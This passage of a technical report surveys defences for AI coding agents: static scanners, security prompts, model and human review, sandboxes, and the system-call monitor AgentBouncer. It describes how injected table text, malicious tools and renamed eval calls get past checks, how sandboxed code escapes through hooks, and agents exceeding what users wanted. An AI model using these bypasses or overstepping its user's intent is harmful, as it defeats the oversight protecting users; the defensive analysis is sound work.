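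Existing counts of flaws in AI-written code would probably not include a strict case. Georgia Tech SSLab's *Vibe Security Radar* listed 78 CVEs that it linked to AI-generated code between May 2025 and March 2026. The monthly number rose from 6 in January to 15 in February and at least 35 in March, according to InfoSecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code*. The ten most recent entries are all in published software, five of them in the OpenClaw agent. One of those five is the familiar mistake of putting an identifier from outside directly into a file path.

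According to AppSec Labs' *ai wrote the code the cve is still yours*, the project starts from a published vulnerability, traces the faulty lines to the change that introduced them, and looks for signs that an AI tool made that change. Throwaway scripts are missing because a script that never entered a repository has no record of changes to trace. If an attacker did take over a machine through text in a table cell, the victim might see only a correct summary, and an investigator who later found the malware might have no script left to examine.

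## Checking generated code before it runs

Before an agent's finished script runs, software or a person can read it and block it. Developers can also tell the model beforehand how to write safe code.

| Measure | What goes in | What it can decide | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security instructions | Guidance in the model's prompt | Nothing directly, though some mistakes become less likely | Mistakes the model makes despite the guidance |
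| Parsing into a syntax tree | The script's text | Whether the script is valid and which functions it calls by name | Where a value came from, and functions called under another name |
| Pattern rules | The text or tree, and a list of risky patterns | Whether a line matches a known mistake | Mistakes that have no recognisable pattern |
| Data-flow analysis | The whole script, and lists of sources and sinks | Whether outside text can reach a sink | Paths through functions that are not on the lists |
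| Review by a second model | The script, usually with the user's request | Whether the code looks dangerous or goes beyond the request | Mistakes the second model does not recognise |
| Human approval | A command or script on the screen | Whether the user wants it to run | Whatever a tired or inexpert reader overlooks |

### Security instructions and SkillShield

In the library example, a developer could add a sentence to the agent's prompt telling it to convert text from web pages to numbers and never evaluate it as code. This takes little effort and can prevent the flaw from being written. But the model can still write the evaluating call, and the instruction won't stop the script from running.

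General security advice seems to be unreliable. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026) tested a hint to follow security best practices and avoid common vulnerabilities, and found that how well it worked compared with another form of guidance varied by agent. Agents wrote safer code when the surrounding code already handled the relevant vulnerabilities, even if they weren't told to imitate it, but a throwaway script usually has no such code around it.

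According to *PRECEPT* (2026), coding agents that fix a vulnerability often reintroduce the same type in later sessions, and published secure-coding principles do not reliably prevent this. Principles drawn from an agent's own mistakes may work better. *PRECEPT* updates the agent's written principles over time, which cut recurrence in new sessions from 26.7% to 11.5%.

*SKILLSHIELD* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, August 2026) also puts written guidance in the prompt, but it targets malicious requests. A language model writes "security skills" of up to 10,000 characters, based either on known attacks or on records of an undefended agent's failures. Each skill describes a type of attack, lists signs of it, such as particular commands or file paths, and instructs the agent to refuse. The whole skill stays in the system prompt throughout the session, so the agent cannot skip loading it.

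They tested six models on RedCode, a benchmark of harmful requests to coding agents. They used half of the cases to write the skills and the other half to test them. The table shows how often an agent carried out a harmful action, averaged over the six models. For comparison, it includes Llama Guard 3, a separate model that filters requests.

| Defence | Skill written from known attacks | Skill written from recorded failures |
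|---|---|---|
| One skill for all types of attack | 43.6% | 40.1% |
| One skill for a group of related types | 36.2% | 35.4% |
| One skill for each type | 14.5% | 10.1% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 42.7% | 42.7% |
| No defence | 67.4% | 67.4% |

The lowest rates require the operator to know the type of attack before any request arrives, which is unrealistic for a general-purpose agent. The 40.1% figure also depends heavily on GPT-oss-120B. With that skill, the model refused only 0.1% of the harmful requests, but 92.5% of its attempts failed to complete the attack. The other five models averaged 46.7%. When the researchers wrapped the requests in role-play, the same skill let through 47.8%, compared with 43.2% for Llama Guard 3.

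SkillShield was more consistent when the request was to write malware. One skill for all types reduced the average severity score from 3.37 to 0.58 out of 10. With skills written from known attacks, the agents refused an average of 0.14% of 731 ordinary software tasks on safety grounds. Skills written from failures sometimes caused more refusals, and one made Qwen3-Coder-Next refuse 16.3% of the tasks. The researchers did not measure whether agents with a skill still completed ordinary tasks.

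These results do not show that SkillShield would make a script written for a harmless request safer. Its rules help a model recognise harmful requests, and a request to total a column of library counts is not one. A developer could put coding rules in the same part of the prompt, but *PRECEPT* is better evidence of what such rules achieve.

### A rule for the library table

Suppose the agent has ignored any guidance and written this script, in which `fetch` downloads the page and `table_rows` splits its table into rows:

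```
page = fetch(address)
total = 0
for row in table_rows(page):
    total = total + eval(row[1])
```

A parser turns the text into a syntax tree. The last line becomes an addition, and one side of it is a call to eval with a table cell as its argument. A plain text search for "eval" would also match the word "evaluation" in a comment, but the tree separates calls from comments. *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (Lunghi, Djire and colleagues, 2026) explains that Bandit builds such a tree and runs security checks on it. Semgrep applies written rules that follow the syntax of the code. Both tools can report the last line because it calls eval, without tracing where the cell came from.

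Data-flow analysis does work that out. CodeQL stores the code in a database and can follow a value from one function to another. A rule for this mistake could report any call to eval whose argument contains text that the script fetched, unless the script has already converted that text to a number. Here, the analysis follows the page from `fetch`, the source, into `table_rows`, then into each row, and from the row's second cell into eval, the sink.

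| What the script does | Rule against any call to eval | Rule against fetched text reaching eval |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluates each cell | Reports it | Reports it |
| Converts each cell to an integer | Accepts it | Accepts it |
| Evaluates a fixed formula that the agent wrote | Reports it, a false alarm | Accepts it |
| Gives each cell to a table library that evaluates it internally | Accepts it, a miss | Accepts it, unless the rule lists that library function as a sink |

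Lunghi and colleagues point out that fixed lists of sources and sinks cause both false alarms and misses, even in mature tools. None of these rules would catch an outdated PDF library.

### How much static checks catch

Static analysis examines code without running it. Its recall is the share of insecure programs it flags, and its precision is the share of flagged programs that are insecure.

The share of insecure programs that scanners catch depends greatly on the code. Lunghi and colleagues ran the scanners Semgrep and Bandit on working programs from three models. On SecEvalPlus, a set of 140 coding tasks with security tests, 62.0% to 87.3% of the working programs were insecure, depending on the model, and the scanners flagged only 4.2% to 5.6% of those. Many of the weaknesses had no pattern in the code for a scanner to match. On 73 tasks from RiskyPy, the scanners flagged 80.0% to 93.8%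 of the insecure programs, but the benchmark's designers had chosen tasks on which scanners raised warnings.

On RiskyPy, a warning was also weak evidence that a program was insecure. Between 47.6% and 61.2% of flagged programs were insecure, compared with 45.5% to 58.0% of all working programs.

CodeQL can also miss most flaws, even though it analyzes data flow. Santos de Moura and colleagues describe an earlier test of code from GitHub Copilot in which CodeQL found the targeted weakness in 18.46% of samples, while people who read the code found it in 73.84%.

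A developer can send a scanner's warning back to the model instead of blocking the script. In one method that Lunghi and colleagues tested, the scanner Semgrep checks the code after each new line. If it finds a problem, the software deletes the flagged line and everything after it, adds the warning to the prompt and lets the model continue. With DeepSeek-V4.1-flash, this raised the share of RiskyPy programs that were working and secure from 52.5% to 64.4% and used 1.7 times as many output tokens. Having the model criticise and rewrite its own code without a scanner reached 63.5%, but used 18.3 times as many. Neither method significantly improved results for the two older Qwen2.5 models.

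Models can also follow a warning when they should not. In BaxBench, which tests web applications, each server must accept connections from outside its container, and a Semgrep rule warns against the setting that allows this. Although the prompt told them to put the task first, the models removed the setting in 79 of 83 cases, and their applications then failed.

Rewriting code to remove a scanner's warnings can hide a flaw instead of fixing it. On RiskyPy, the methods that used a scanner significantly increased the share of working programs without warnings in all 12 comparisons, but an independent judgment of security showed a significant gain in only two of them.

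### CodeShield

CodeShield scans code written by language models. *LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2025) presents it as one of three defences in Meta's open-source framework for protecting agents. The other two look for prompt injection and for signs that an agent has departed from its goal. Meta uses the framework in production.

CodeShield works in two stages. The first quickly scans for suspicious patterns, and code that matches one goes to a second, more thorough analysis. According to Meta's *CodeShield* page, the scanner uses Semgrep rules and regular expressions, and covers eight programming languages and more than 50 classes of weakness. About 90% of inputs need only the first stage and usually finish in under 70 milliseconds. The second stage averages around 300 milliseconds.

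*CYBERSECEVAL 3* (2024), Meta's paper on the security risks of its Llama 3 models, reports a precision of 96% and a recall of 79% for an earlier version of the scanner, which covered seven languages. Meta's researchers measured both by labelling 50 pieces of model-written code in each language by hand and comparing their labels with the scanner's results. The same percentages had already appeared in *Purple Llama CyberSecEval* (2023), so they come from code that older models wrote for Meta's own test cases.

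Suppose CodeShield checks 1,000 scripts, of which 300 are flawed. This is close to the 31% that *CYBERSECEVAL 3* reports for the largest Llama 3 model when it completed existing code, on prompts likely to produce insecure code. The scanner catches

$$0.79 \times 300 = 237$$

flawed scripts and misses 63. If these 237 make up 96% of everything it flags, the total number of flags is

$$\frac{237}{0.96} \approx 247$$

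so about 10 sound scripts get a false alarm. If only 100 of the 1,000 scripts are flawed and sound scripts cause false alarms at the same rate, precision falls.

| | 300 of 1,000 scripts flawed | 100 of 1,000 scripts flawed |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed scripts caught | 237 | 79 |
| Flawed scripts missed | 63 | 21 |
| Sound scripts flagged | 10 | 13 |
| Flagged scripts that are flawed | 96% | 86% |
| Accepted scripts that are flawed | 8.4% | 2.3% |

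Checking all 1,000 scripts one after another would take about a minute and a half, and 63 of the original 300 flawed scripts would still run. That is a large improvement for little delay, but it depends on the scanner's recall. With a recall of 5%, about what Semgrep and Bandit achieved on SecEvalPlus, the scanner would catch only 15 of the 300.

### Blocklists and allowlists

When a blocklist forbids calls to eval, a Python program can still reach the function by many routes. It can store the function under a new name and call that instead. It can build the function's name while running, so that the full name never appears in the code. It can also reach a forbidden library through a permitted one, if the permitted library has imported it. Researchers used routes of this kind to get past the original checks in Semantic Kernel and PandasAI.

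Shell commands are just as hard to filter. SC Media's *Shell injection flaw found in 10 of 11 open-source AI agents* (2026) reports that the security firm Adversa AI found command filters unreliable in most of the open-source agents it tested.

An allowlist is safer than a blocklist whenever its author can list everything a legitimate program needs. The author of a blocklist has to anticipate every dangerous route, and one omission can let an attacker in, whereas an omission from an allowlist only blocks something harmless, and the user will probably notice and complain.

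This is easy for a cell in the library table, where the allowlist needs only numbers, plus signs and perhaps brackets. A checker can parse the cell, confirm that its syntax tree contains nothing else and then compute the sum, so 2+2 still gives 4. The checker rejects an expression that opens a file because it contains a function call, and no function calls are allowed.

A whole script needs much more. Even the short script above has to download a page, parse it and loop over its rows, and other tasks may need to read files or draw charts. An allowlist that permits downloading and reading files also permits a script that reads a private file and sends it to a stranger. The allowlist's author can remove these permissions, but then many useful scripts will fail.

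Permission settings for coding agents have the same problem. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, users can list shell commands that may run without approval. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) found that 49.5% of active command-line users had created such a rule by June 2026. By its count, 5% allowed any command, and another 43% allowed an interpreter such as Python to run anything. These permissions are essentially the same, so an allowlist with even one entry of either kind restricts very little.

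Developers can often avoid the problem by not running generated code. NVIDIA recommends identifying the operation described in the model's answer and matching it to one of a fixed set of permitted functions. For the library table, the model could choose an "add up a column" function and supply the column number. The developer writes and tests the function once, and the model never produces a script. But the agent can do only what the developer has foreseen. For anything else, NVIDIA again recommends a sandbox.

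### Review by a second model

A second model can look for mistakes that no written rule describes, and it can compare a script with the user's request. *Evaluating LLM Security Review Agents with Operationally Sourced Ground Truth* (2026) cites earlier research in which seven models consistently outperformed leading static analysers at finding security defects during code review.

A model reviewer has weaknesses of its own. *The End of Code Review* (2026), which argues for replacing human inspection with agents, acknowledges that a reviewer from the same model family as the writer may have the same blind spots. It adds that a model may approve a change that an unsure person would usually question. The paper suggests requiring several different models to agree. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) found that models also often reject correct code, and that more elaborate prompts can make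 this worse.

Claude Code's auto mode uses a second model in place of most approval prompts. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how it checks an action:

1. Some actions, such as reading a file or editing one inside the project, go ahead without review. So do commands that the user has allowed with a narrow rule, such as running a code formatter. Auto mode sets aside rules that are broad enough to allow any code.
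2. For everything else, including other shell commands, the reviewing model receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. The software removes the agent's explanations and everything its tools returned.
3. The reviewer gives a quick yes or no, with instructions to block if in doubt.
4. If it blocks the action, it considers the same material again, this time with written reasoning.
5. If it still blocks the action, the agent receives the reason and can try a safer approach.

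The reviewer sees code inside a tool call. It does not see the agent's explanations, because they might persuade it to approve something dangerous, or tool results, because they may contain prompt injections. If the agent writes a script to a file and then runs it, the reviewer is instructed to judge what the script does.

In Anthropic's first published tests, the reviewer blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary tool calls by employees. It missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent went further than the user wanted. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer detected the danger but wrongly classified it as something the user had agreed to.

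These tests concern harmful actions, such as deleting shared files or sending data outside the company. A script that evaluates table cells looks much more ordinary. The reviewer might notice the call to eval, but Anthropic's tests do not show how often it would. A model that reviews code specifically for security could do better on such a script, but it would add a step.

The results of any review also depend on what counts as secure. When Lunghi and colleagues asked two experienced software engineers to label the same 50 programs, the engineers agreed on only 33. One judged 30 programs secure and the other 17. A model judge agreed with each of them more often than they agreed with each other.

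### Human approval

Many agents, like Auto-GPT, ask the user to approve commands before running them. In principle, this is the best-informed check, because the user knows what they wanted and which files matter.

Users of Claude Code accept 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic. This rate alone does not prove carelessness, because most of the prompts probably concern safe commands. Users also reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, so they do read some requests carefully.

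In a more direct experiment with 1,053 paid testers, researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt during a coding session with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Testers rejected the command 13.6% of the time, whereas auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' rejection rate was about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

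The comparison probably exaggerates the difference for careful users. The testers worked in an artificial environment where mistakes could not damage anything they owned, and Anthropic published the results to explain why it was making auto mode the default. Anthropic still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to production systems. But the testers' results may be too optimistic for flawed scripts, because the commands in the experiment were clearly dangerous, while a call that evaluates table cells looks harmless to anyone who does not know the risk.

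### The data that arrives later

The most serious criticism of all these checks is that they examine the code without the data it will process. The script that evaluates spreadsheet cells gives correct totals until a cell contains a malicious expression, and an outdated PDF library does no harm until it opens a malicious file.

A checker must therefore judge a script for every page or file it might read. Rejecting every script that some input could exploit would block a lot of useful code, but accepting every script that works on ordinary input would let through the script that evaluates its input. Showing the data to a reviewing model adds another risk, because hostile text could mislead it, which is why Anthropic removes tool results.

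NVIDIA concludes that filters should be only an additional layer of defense. They reduce opportunistic attacks, but a determined attacker will get past them, and relying on them alone creates a false sense of security.

This argument is strongest when an attacker controls the code. When an agent is compromised without a change in its goal, the agent writes the script and the attacker controls only the data. An attacker may look for a way around a blocklist, but an agent that makes a mistake usually calls `eval` by its ordinary name. However, an agent that keeps rewriting its code until a scanner stops reporting problems may end up with the same flaw in a form the scanner misses.

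A checker can also flag code that evaluates a page's text without seeing the page. Loading a pickle file from an untrusted source and putting outside text into a shell command are similar mistakes, and Bandit and Semgrep both have rules for these patterns. The fixes are usually small, so a check that takes a fraction of a second can help remove some of the most common flaws before any hostile data arrives. Limits on the running script, such as refusing a system call that would open a password file, have to protect against the flaws the check misses.

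## Limiting what running code can reach

Because attackers will exploit some generated code, containment limits what they gain from it. A sandbox applies the same limits to sound and flawed scripts, so some sound scripts fail.

### Kinds of sandbox

Every program relies on the kernel, the core of the operating system, to open files and network connections. Sandboxes differ mainly in how much of the host, including its kernel, they share with the code running inside them.

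| Kind | What it isolates | What it shares with the host | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-process restriction | The functions and names that code can use | Memory, privileges and kernel | Almost none to run, but very hard to get right |
| Operating-system rules | Files, network and other processes | The kernel and any files the rules allow | Some tools stop working, and each system needs its own rules |
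| Container | A separate set of files, processes and network settings | The kernel and any shared folders | Someone has to build and update the container's contents |
| WebAssembly | Memory and all outside functions | The process that contains it and the functions it receives | Many libraries are missing |
| Small virtual machine | A whole operating system with its own kernel | Hardware and any shared folders | Memory and start-up time |
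| Remote sandbox | A computer elsewhere | Only what helpers carry across | Delay, fees and sending data to a provider |

Restricting code from within the application's own process is the weakest way to limit what it can reach. Semantic Kernel did this by removing Python's built-in functions before evaluating a hotel filter, but Microsoft's researchers got around the restriction because the filter still ran inside the application.

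With operating-system rules, the kernel refuses any request that a policy does not permit. macOS has Seatbelt built in for this, and many agents on Linux use Bubblewrap. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* explains why such rules work better than controls in the agent's own software. The agent's software can inspect a command before it starts but cannot monitor the programs that the command launches, while the kernel's rules cover those programs too.

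Containers, such as the optional one for PandasAI, normally share the host's kernel, as do Seatbelt and Bubblewrap. A flaw in that kernel could give sandboxed code control of the whole machine. gVisor reduces this risk for containers by handling their system calls in a second kernel that runs as an ordinary program. Google's *Sandboxing in Gemini CLI* calls gVisor the strongest isolation available for its coding agent, but the options it describes don't include full virtual machines, which NVIDIA considers potentially stronger.

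WebAssembly is a portable instruction format. A WebAssembly program has its own block of memory and can call only the functions that the surrounding application gives it, so it cannot open files unless the application supplies a function for that. This is enough for a script that adds up a column, but it suits many other scripts badly because Python libraries with compiled parts need special WebAssembly versions and a script usually cannot start other programs.

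Code running in a virtual machine does not share the host's kernel. Docker sells sandboxes that run each agent in its own small virtual machine. Its claim that there is "no path back to the host" is too strong, because the product also gives the agent selected access to the user's files, network and secrets. An attacker who takes over the agent's code can use any access the user has granted without breaking out of the virtual machine.

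Slower running time is a weak reason to avoid stronger kinds of isolation. NVIDIA finds that virtualisation often adds little delay compared with the time an agent spends waiting for its model to respond, and Google describes container overhead as minimal after the first build.

### Controls on network, files and secrets

Even a sandbox with its own kernel protects little if it contains the user's passwords and has an open internet connection. OpenAI's *Sandbox security* warns developers that generated code can use any files, credentials and network access available in its environment. The rules for what the code can access therefore matter at least as much as the kind of sandbox.

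NVIDIA's red team, which attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses, wrote the company's guidance mainly with prompt injection in mind. The controls also work against an exploited script, because they restrict what a process can do regardless of what caused the action. NVIDIA considers three of them mandatory: limits on network connections, on writes outside the workspace (the folder the agent is working in), and on changes to configuration files.

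Blocking connections to arbitrary sites prevents an attacker from controlling the machine remotely and from sending stolen data out. NVIDIA also advises limiting which servers can answer name lookups, since a lookup can carry data out. The block should extend to the user's machine and local network, or an exploited script could contact an unprotected local service like the one in AutoJack. Cursor's *sandbox.json reference* describes a default block on private addresses and on the address where cloud machines get information about themselves, which can include credentials.

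The limit on writes outside the workspace exists because some files take effect automatically. For example, a shell reads its startup file whenever the user opens a terminal. If a sandboxed script could add a line to that file, the line would later run with the user's full privileges, even if the sandbox no longer existed.

Configuration files inside the workspace need protection as well. A project folder can contain an agent's settings, including hooks, which are commands that run automatically at certain moments, often outside the sandbox. According to The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them*, programs outside a sandbox can trust and run files written inside it. NVIDIA therefore wants to prevent agents from changing configuration files, even with the user's approval, so that users can only edit them by hand.

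One recommended control is to keep secrets (passwords, keys and access tokens) from the agent. Programs commonly receive secrets through environment variables, which are named values that a process passes to the programs it starts. NVIDIA recommends starting the sandbox with no or very few credentials and having a separate service supply short-lived tokens for the task at hand. It also recommends blocking reads outside the workspace.

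Claude Code and GitHub's Copilot command-line agent can give a command a placeholder instead of a real credential. When the command contacts an approved site, a proxy outside the sandbox substitutes the real value. An attacker who controls the command can print only the placeholder, but may still be able to use the credential at the approved site while the command runs, so the credential's permissions should also be narrow.

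NVIDIA's last recommendation is to replace the sandbox regularly. A sandbox that runs for weeks accumulates downloaded packages, old scripts, cached credentials and material from earlier projects that an attacker could find. The cleanest solution is a fresh environment for each task, although NVIDIA also accepts rebuilding a virtual machine on a schedule, such as weekly. Google Cloud's *Managed Agents API on Agent Platform sandbox environment*, by contrast, describes a remote sandbox that keeps its files across turns of a conversation. This helps with long jobs but leaves more for a later attacker to steal.

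Network isolation and file isolation depend on each other. Anthropic points out that without network isolation, a compromised agent could send out files such as the keys for logging in to other machines. Without file isolation, it could alter the system to regain network access.

NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents* describes six months of red-team testing of agents. When an agent could connect only to approved destinations, the testers had to do everything through the agent, which slowed them down and made their attacks less reliable. They still often obtained secrets by persuading the agent to reveal them in its replies, which is why keeping secrets out of the sandbox matters even when network access is restricted. NVIDIA does not say how many agents it tested or how often each control held, so this is experienced opinion more than measurement.

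### The library script after an exploit

Suppose a hostile expression in the library table has taken over the script. The table below compares the script running under the user's own account with the same script in a sandbox with all of these controls.

| What the attacker attempts | User's own account | Sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Read the user's passwords and private files | Possible | Blocked, because they are not there |
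| Send data to a server | Possible | Blocked |
| Contact other programs on the machine | Possible | Blocked |
| Install something that runs again later | Possible | Lost when the sandbox is deleted |
| Read the page and other files supplied for the task | Possible | Possible |
| Waste processor time or disk space | Possible | Possible up to any limit the operator sets |
| Return a false total | Possible | Possible |
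| Return text that misleads the model | Possible | Possible if the agent accepts text |

The restriction in the second row can still let a script connect to an attacker. In the earlier example, the script downloaded the page itself, so its network allowlist would have to include the page's website, even if the attacker runs that website. A safer agent would have a separate tool download the page and place a copy in the sandbox, where the script could read it without a network connection.

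OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes a similar separation in the cloud version of Codex. A setup phase can use the network to install what the project needs. OpenAI then removes any configured secrets before the agent starts, and the agent works offline by default.

A sandbox cannot stop injected code from producing a false total. The cells 7, 12 and 2+2 add up to 23, but the injected code could make the script return 900. NVIDIA explicitly excludes inaccurate and manipulated output from its guidance and treats it as the user's responsibility.

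How much this matters depends on how much of the data the attacker already controls. Someone who controls the whole page could put false numbers in the table without an exploit. But if the attacker wrote only one row of a shared page, or the script combines the page with the user's own records, the exploit lets them falsify figures they could not otherwise change.

The script's output, listed in the last row, goes back into the agent's prompt, so injected code could return instructions instead of a number. This could turn the compromise into an ordinary prompt injection. If the model followed the instructions, its goal would have changed, and it could pursue the new goal with any tools it has that run outside the sandbox. For the library task, a developer can close this route by rejecting any output that is not a number. This check would not work for a script that is supposed to return part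 of the page's text.

Leaking secrets through the agent's reply is less of a danger here than in NVIDIA's tests, where the testers were talking to the agent and could read its replies. Someone who writes a library page sees the agent's summary only if the agent publishes it or sends it somewhere they can read it.

### Helpers that cross the boundary

A sandbox needs some way to bring data in and take results out. If a helper does this with the host's privileges, a flaw in the helper can undo the isolation, as happened with CVE-2026-25592, the file-transfer flaw in Semantic Kernel.

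Semantic Kernel has a plugin that runs a model's Python code in a sandbox in Microsoft's cloud. Helper functions on the host transfer files between the host and the sandbox. In the framework's .NET version, a developer had accidentally marked the download function as a tool that the model could call. The model could then choose where on the host the function saved a file, and the function did not check the location. Microsoft says an attacker who controlled the model through prompt injection could have used this to run code on the host, without any flaw in the sandbox.

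The maintainers removed the marking, so the model can no longer call the function. They also added a check that applies when developers call it from their own code. The check resolves the path to its full form before comparing it with a list of permitted directories. The order matters, as gpt-engineer's flawed path check showed. Version 1.71.0 of the .NET package includes the fix.

The upload function had a related flaw in both the .NET and Python versions. It accepted any path on the host, so a hijacked agent could copy private files into the sandbox. The maintainers added similar protection, but developers have to switch it on.

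The boundary of a sandbox includes every function that moves files across it, every folder it shares with the host and every proxy that forwards its connections. Developers should distrust what these components receive as much as they distrust the code running inside the sandbox. For example, an attacker may have chosen the name of a file that comes out of the sandbox.

### What coding agents isolate by default

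By late 2026 most of the main coding agents had a sandbox for commands on the user's own machine, but in several it was off until the user enabled it. The following defaults come from the makers' documentation, from June 2026 for Codex, August for Gemini CLI, and October or November for the others. All five agents restrict where sandboxed commands can write, mostly to the project and temporary folders.

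| Agent | Is the sandbox on by default? | What sandboxed commands can read | What sandboxed commands can contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | Yes | Almost all files | Nothing |
| Cursor | Yes in the recommended mode, for commands that can run in it | Almost all files | A built-in list of package and developer sites |
| Claude Code | No | Almost all files, including credentials | Nothing until the user or a reviewing model allows a site |
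| Copilot CLI | No | The project and selected system and tool locations | The internet, but not the local network |
| Gemini CLI on macOS | No | Most files | The internet |

OpenAI describes Codex's default as a balance between effectiveness and safety. Cursor's network rule is looser. According to Cursor's *Run Modes*, its built-in list of allowed destinations includes GitHub, the main package registries and several cloud storage services. The list reduces the ways data can leave, but some remain because anyone can open an account with some of these services. In October 2026 Cursor added a setting that requires approval before the agent reads files outside the workspace, but the default still allows such reads.

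GitHub's *Using local sandboxing* explains that a sandboxed command in Copilot CLI can use the internet but does not get access to the user's whole home directory. This is nearly the opposite of Codex, which protects the files a command can read by closing off the network. Copilot CLI protects most files by keeping commands from reading them. Project files have less protection in Copilot CLI than in Codex, because a command can read them and also use the internet.

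Some code editors have their own sandboxes. Zed now runs its agent's terminal commands in one by default, with no network access and no writes outside the project. Visual Studio Code has an optional sandbox, which Microsoft's *Manage approvals and permissions* lists as in preview on macOS and Linux and experimental on Windows. According to Microsoft's *Understand trust and safety for AI agents*, turning it on does not block outbound connections unless the user also configures that.

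A sandbox may also cover only part of what an agent runs. Anthropic states that Claude Code's sandbox covers only shell commands and the processes they start. The agent's file and web tools follow separate permission rules, and hooks and local MCP servers run with the user's full access. Claude Code has no sandbox on native Windows. On other systems, if the sandbox cannot start because a component is missing, commands run without it unless the user has changed a setting. Anthropic advises people who want one boundary around everything to run the whole agent in a container or virtual machine, which is close to what NVIDIA recommends.

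Most of these products also allow exceptions to the sandbox. When it blocks a command, Claude Code, Cursor and Copilot CLI can propose rerunning the command outside it, subject to approval by the user, a saved rule or a reviewing model. When the user decides, security again depends on user approval, the weak check that the sandbox was meant to replace. In Copilot CLI, a command run outside the sandbox may also receive real credentials instead of placeholders. NVIDIA wants a fresh approval for every exception, but Claude Code lets a user approve a site permanently. Administrators can turn off reruns outside the sandbox in Claude Code and Copilot CLI.

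### Lost usefulness

Users have good reasons to want exceptions to a sandbox's limits. In Claude Code's sandbox, most database tools and plain remote logins cannot connect even to an approved site, because they don't use the proxy. *Sandboxed terminal looses ability to use venv/node_modules (or anything in .gitignore)*, a user's post on Google's developer forum, reports that the Antigravity editor's sandbox blocked the project's own copy of Python. The sandbox hid everything listed in `.gitignore`, the file that tells version control what to leave out, and developers routinely list installed packages there. The user's workarounds included temporarily disabling the list, which also removed the protection it gave.

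The version-control program Git shows how precisely designers have to set these limits. Git stores a project's history in a folder that also contains hooks, which are scripts it runs automatically. Zed and Codex block sandboxed commands from writing anywhere in that folder. This protects the hooks but also prevents the agent from saving its work to the history without leaving the sandbox. Claude Code and Cursor protect the hooks and the main settings file but leave other parts of the folder writable. This is more useful, but it is safe only if the designers have identified every dangerous file.

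A sandbox can also make an agent more useful. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* argues that Claude can work more freely within boundaries set in advance than when it must ask permission before each action. Cursor reports that its sandboxed agents stop 40% less often than unsandboxed ones. People might also read prompts more carefully when there are fewer of them, though neither Anthropic's argument nor Cursor's figure shows that they do.

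How tightly to restrict running code depends on the task. An agent that develops software may need to install packages, start a test server and publish changes. GitHub's *Configuring local sandbox settings* says that Copilot's default policy permits common tasks like these, and advises users to tighten it when a project doesn't need the network or is next to sensitive folders. The University of Cambridge recommends starting with a small allowlist of sites and extending it for each project. Its engineers keep the list in the project's repository, where a colleague sees each addition before it takes effect.

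A script that summarises one page only has to read a file that another tool has already downloaded and return a short result, so a sandbox with no network, no secrets and no access to the user's folders hardly limits it. An agent that uses the same policy for this script and for software development gives the script far more access than it needs. Running throwaway scripts in a separate, stricter sandbox avoids this without making the development tools harder to use.

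## Controlling what the code does while it runs

A sandbox applies rules written before the script starts. Other defences make decisions while the code runs. AgentBouncer evaluates the requests the code makes to the operating system, and CaMeL tracks where each piece of data came from and what the agent may do with it.

### A record that looks harmless

Many defences inspect the trajectory, which consists of the prompt, the agent's tool calls and their outputs. *AgentBouncer* (Joos and Pradel, 2026) gives an example of an attack that leaves no sign there. An agent fixing a bug calls a tool named `validate_patch`, which checks that a proposed change is well formed. The tool does this correctly and returns the expected result, but also deletes a system file containing hashed group passwords.

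The library script would leave a similar trajectory. A careful reader of the script might notice the call that evaluates the cell's text, but could not tell from the trajectory whether the call did any damage on this run, because the text might never appear there.

The damage does appear in the script's system calls, the requests it makes to the kernel. Since the 1990s, security researchers have confined untrusted programs by checking their system calls.

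Guo, Liu and colleagues (2024), who built *RedCode*, the benchmark behind SkillShield's tests, also distrusted trajectories because they may lack the information needed to identify a risk. After each test, their scripts inspect the machine, for example to check whether a file still exists. This works well for a benchmark, but a defence has to act before the file is deleted.

### How AgentBouncer decides

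AgentBouncer runs outside the container where the agent's tools run. It handles system calls that involve files, programs, processes or the network:

1. The kernel pauses the call and passes it to AgentBouncer, which reduces it to an operation, a target and, for files, whether the program wants to read or write.
2. AgentBouncer looks for an earlier decision on the same request during this task.
3. If there is none, it checks 60 fixed rules. All of them allow something that most tasks need, such as running standard system programs.
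4. It then checks whether an earlier decision allowed everything in the same folder or under the same web address.
5. If nothing matches, a language model called the arbiter decides.
6. The kernel carries out the call if AgentBouncer allows it. Otherwise the call fails with a permission error and never takes effect.

The arbiter receives the user's task, the current tool call, the agent's stated reason for it, and the request. It does not receive tool outputs, which might contain injected instructions. It judges whether the request is necessary for the task and whether it is safe. It should refuse an unsafe request however useful it seems. The less necessary a request looks, the more certain the arbiter must be that it is safe. For example, adding a line to the shell's startup file is reasonable if the user wants to change where the shell looks for programs, but not if the user wants to edit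 a README.

A refusal blocks one system call and leaves the program running. Many programs can cope with this. For instance, the command that lists files shows the owners' numeric IDs if it cannot look up their names. AgentBouncer also tells the agent what the arbiter refused.

Network traffic is harder to review because a system call reveals only an address and a port, so installing a package can look the same as sending stolen data to an attacker. AgentBouncer forces outside traffic through a proxy that decrypts web requests and shows the arbiter the full address and contents. It allows connections within the machine without review, since they cannot carry data out. On a developer's own laptop, this exemption could let an exploited script reach an unprotected local service, like the one in AutoJack.

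The fixed rules and saved decisions save time and money. Tasks without an attack required an average of 28,167 decisions, of which the arbiter made 7.8. Joos and Pradel calculate that sending every request to the arbiter would take about 25 hours and cost $13 per task.

### The test of 340 attacks

Joos and Pradel took 17 of RedCode's 25 risk categories and wrote five variations of each, giving 85 harmful goals. These included deleting system files, stealing credentials and giving an attacker remote control. They tried to achieve each goal by four routes while the agent worked on a real bug-fixing task:

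- an instruction in the task description to run a harmful command
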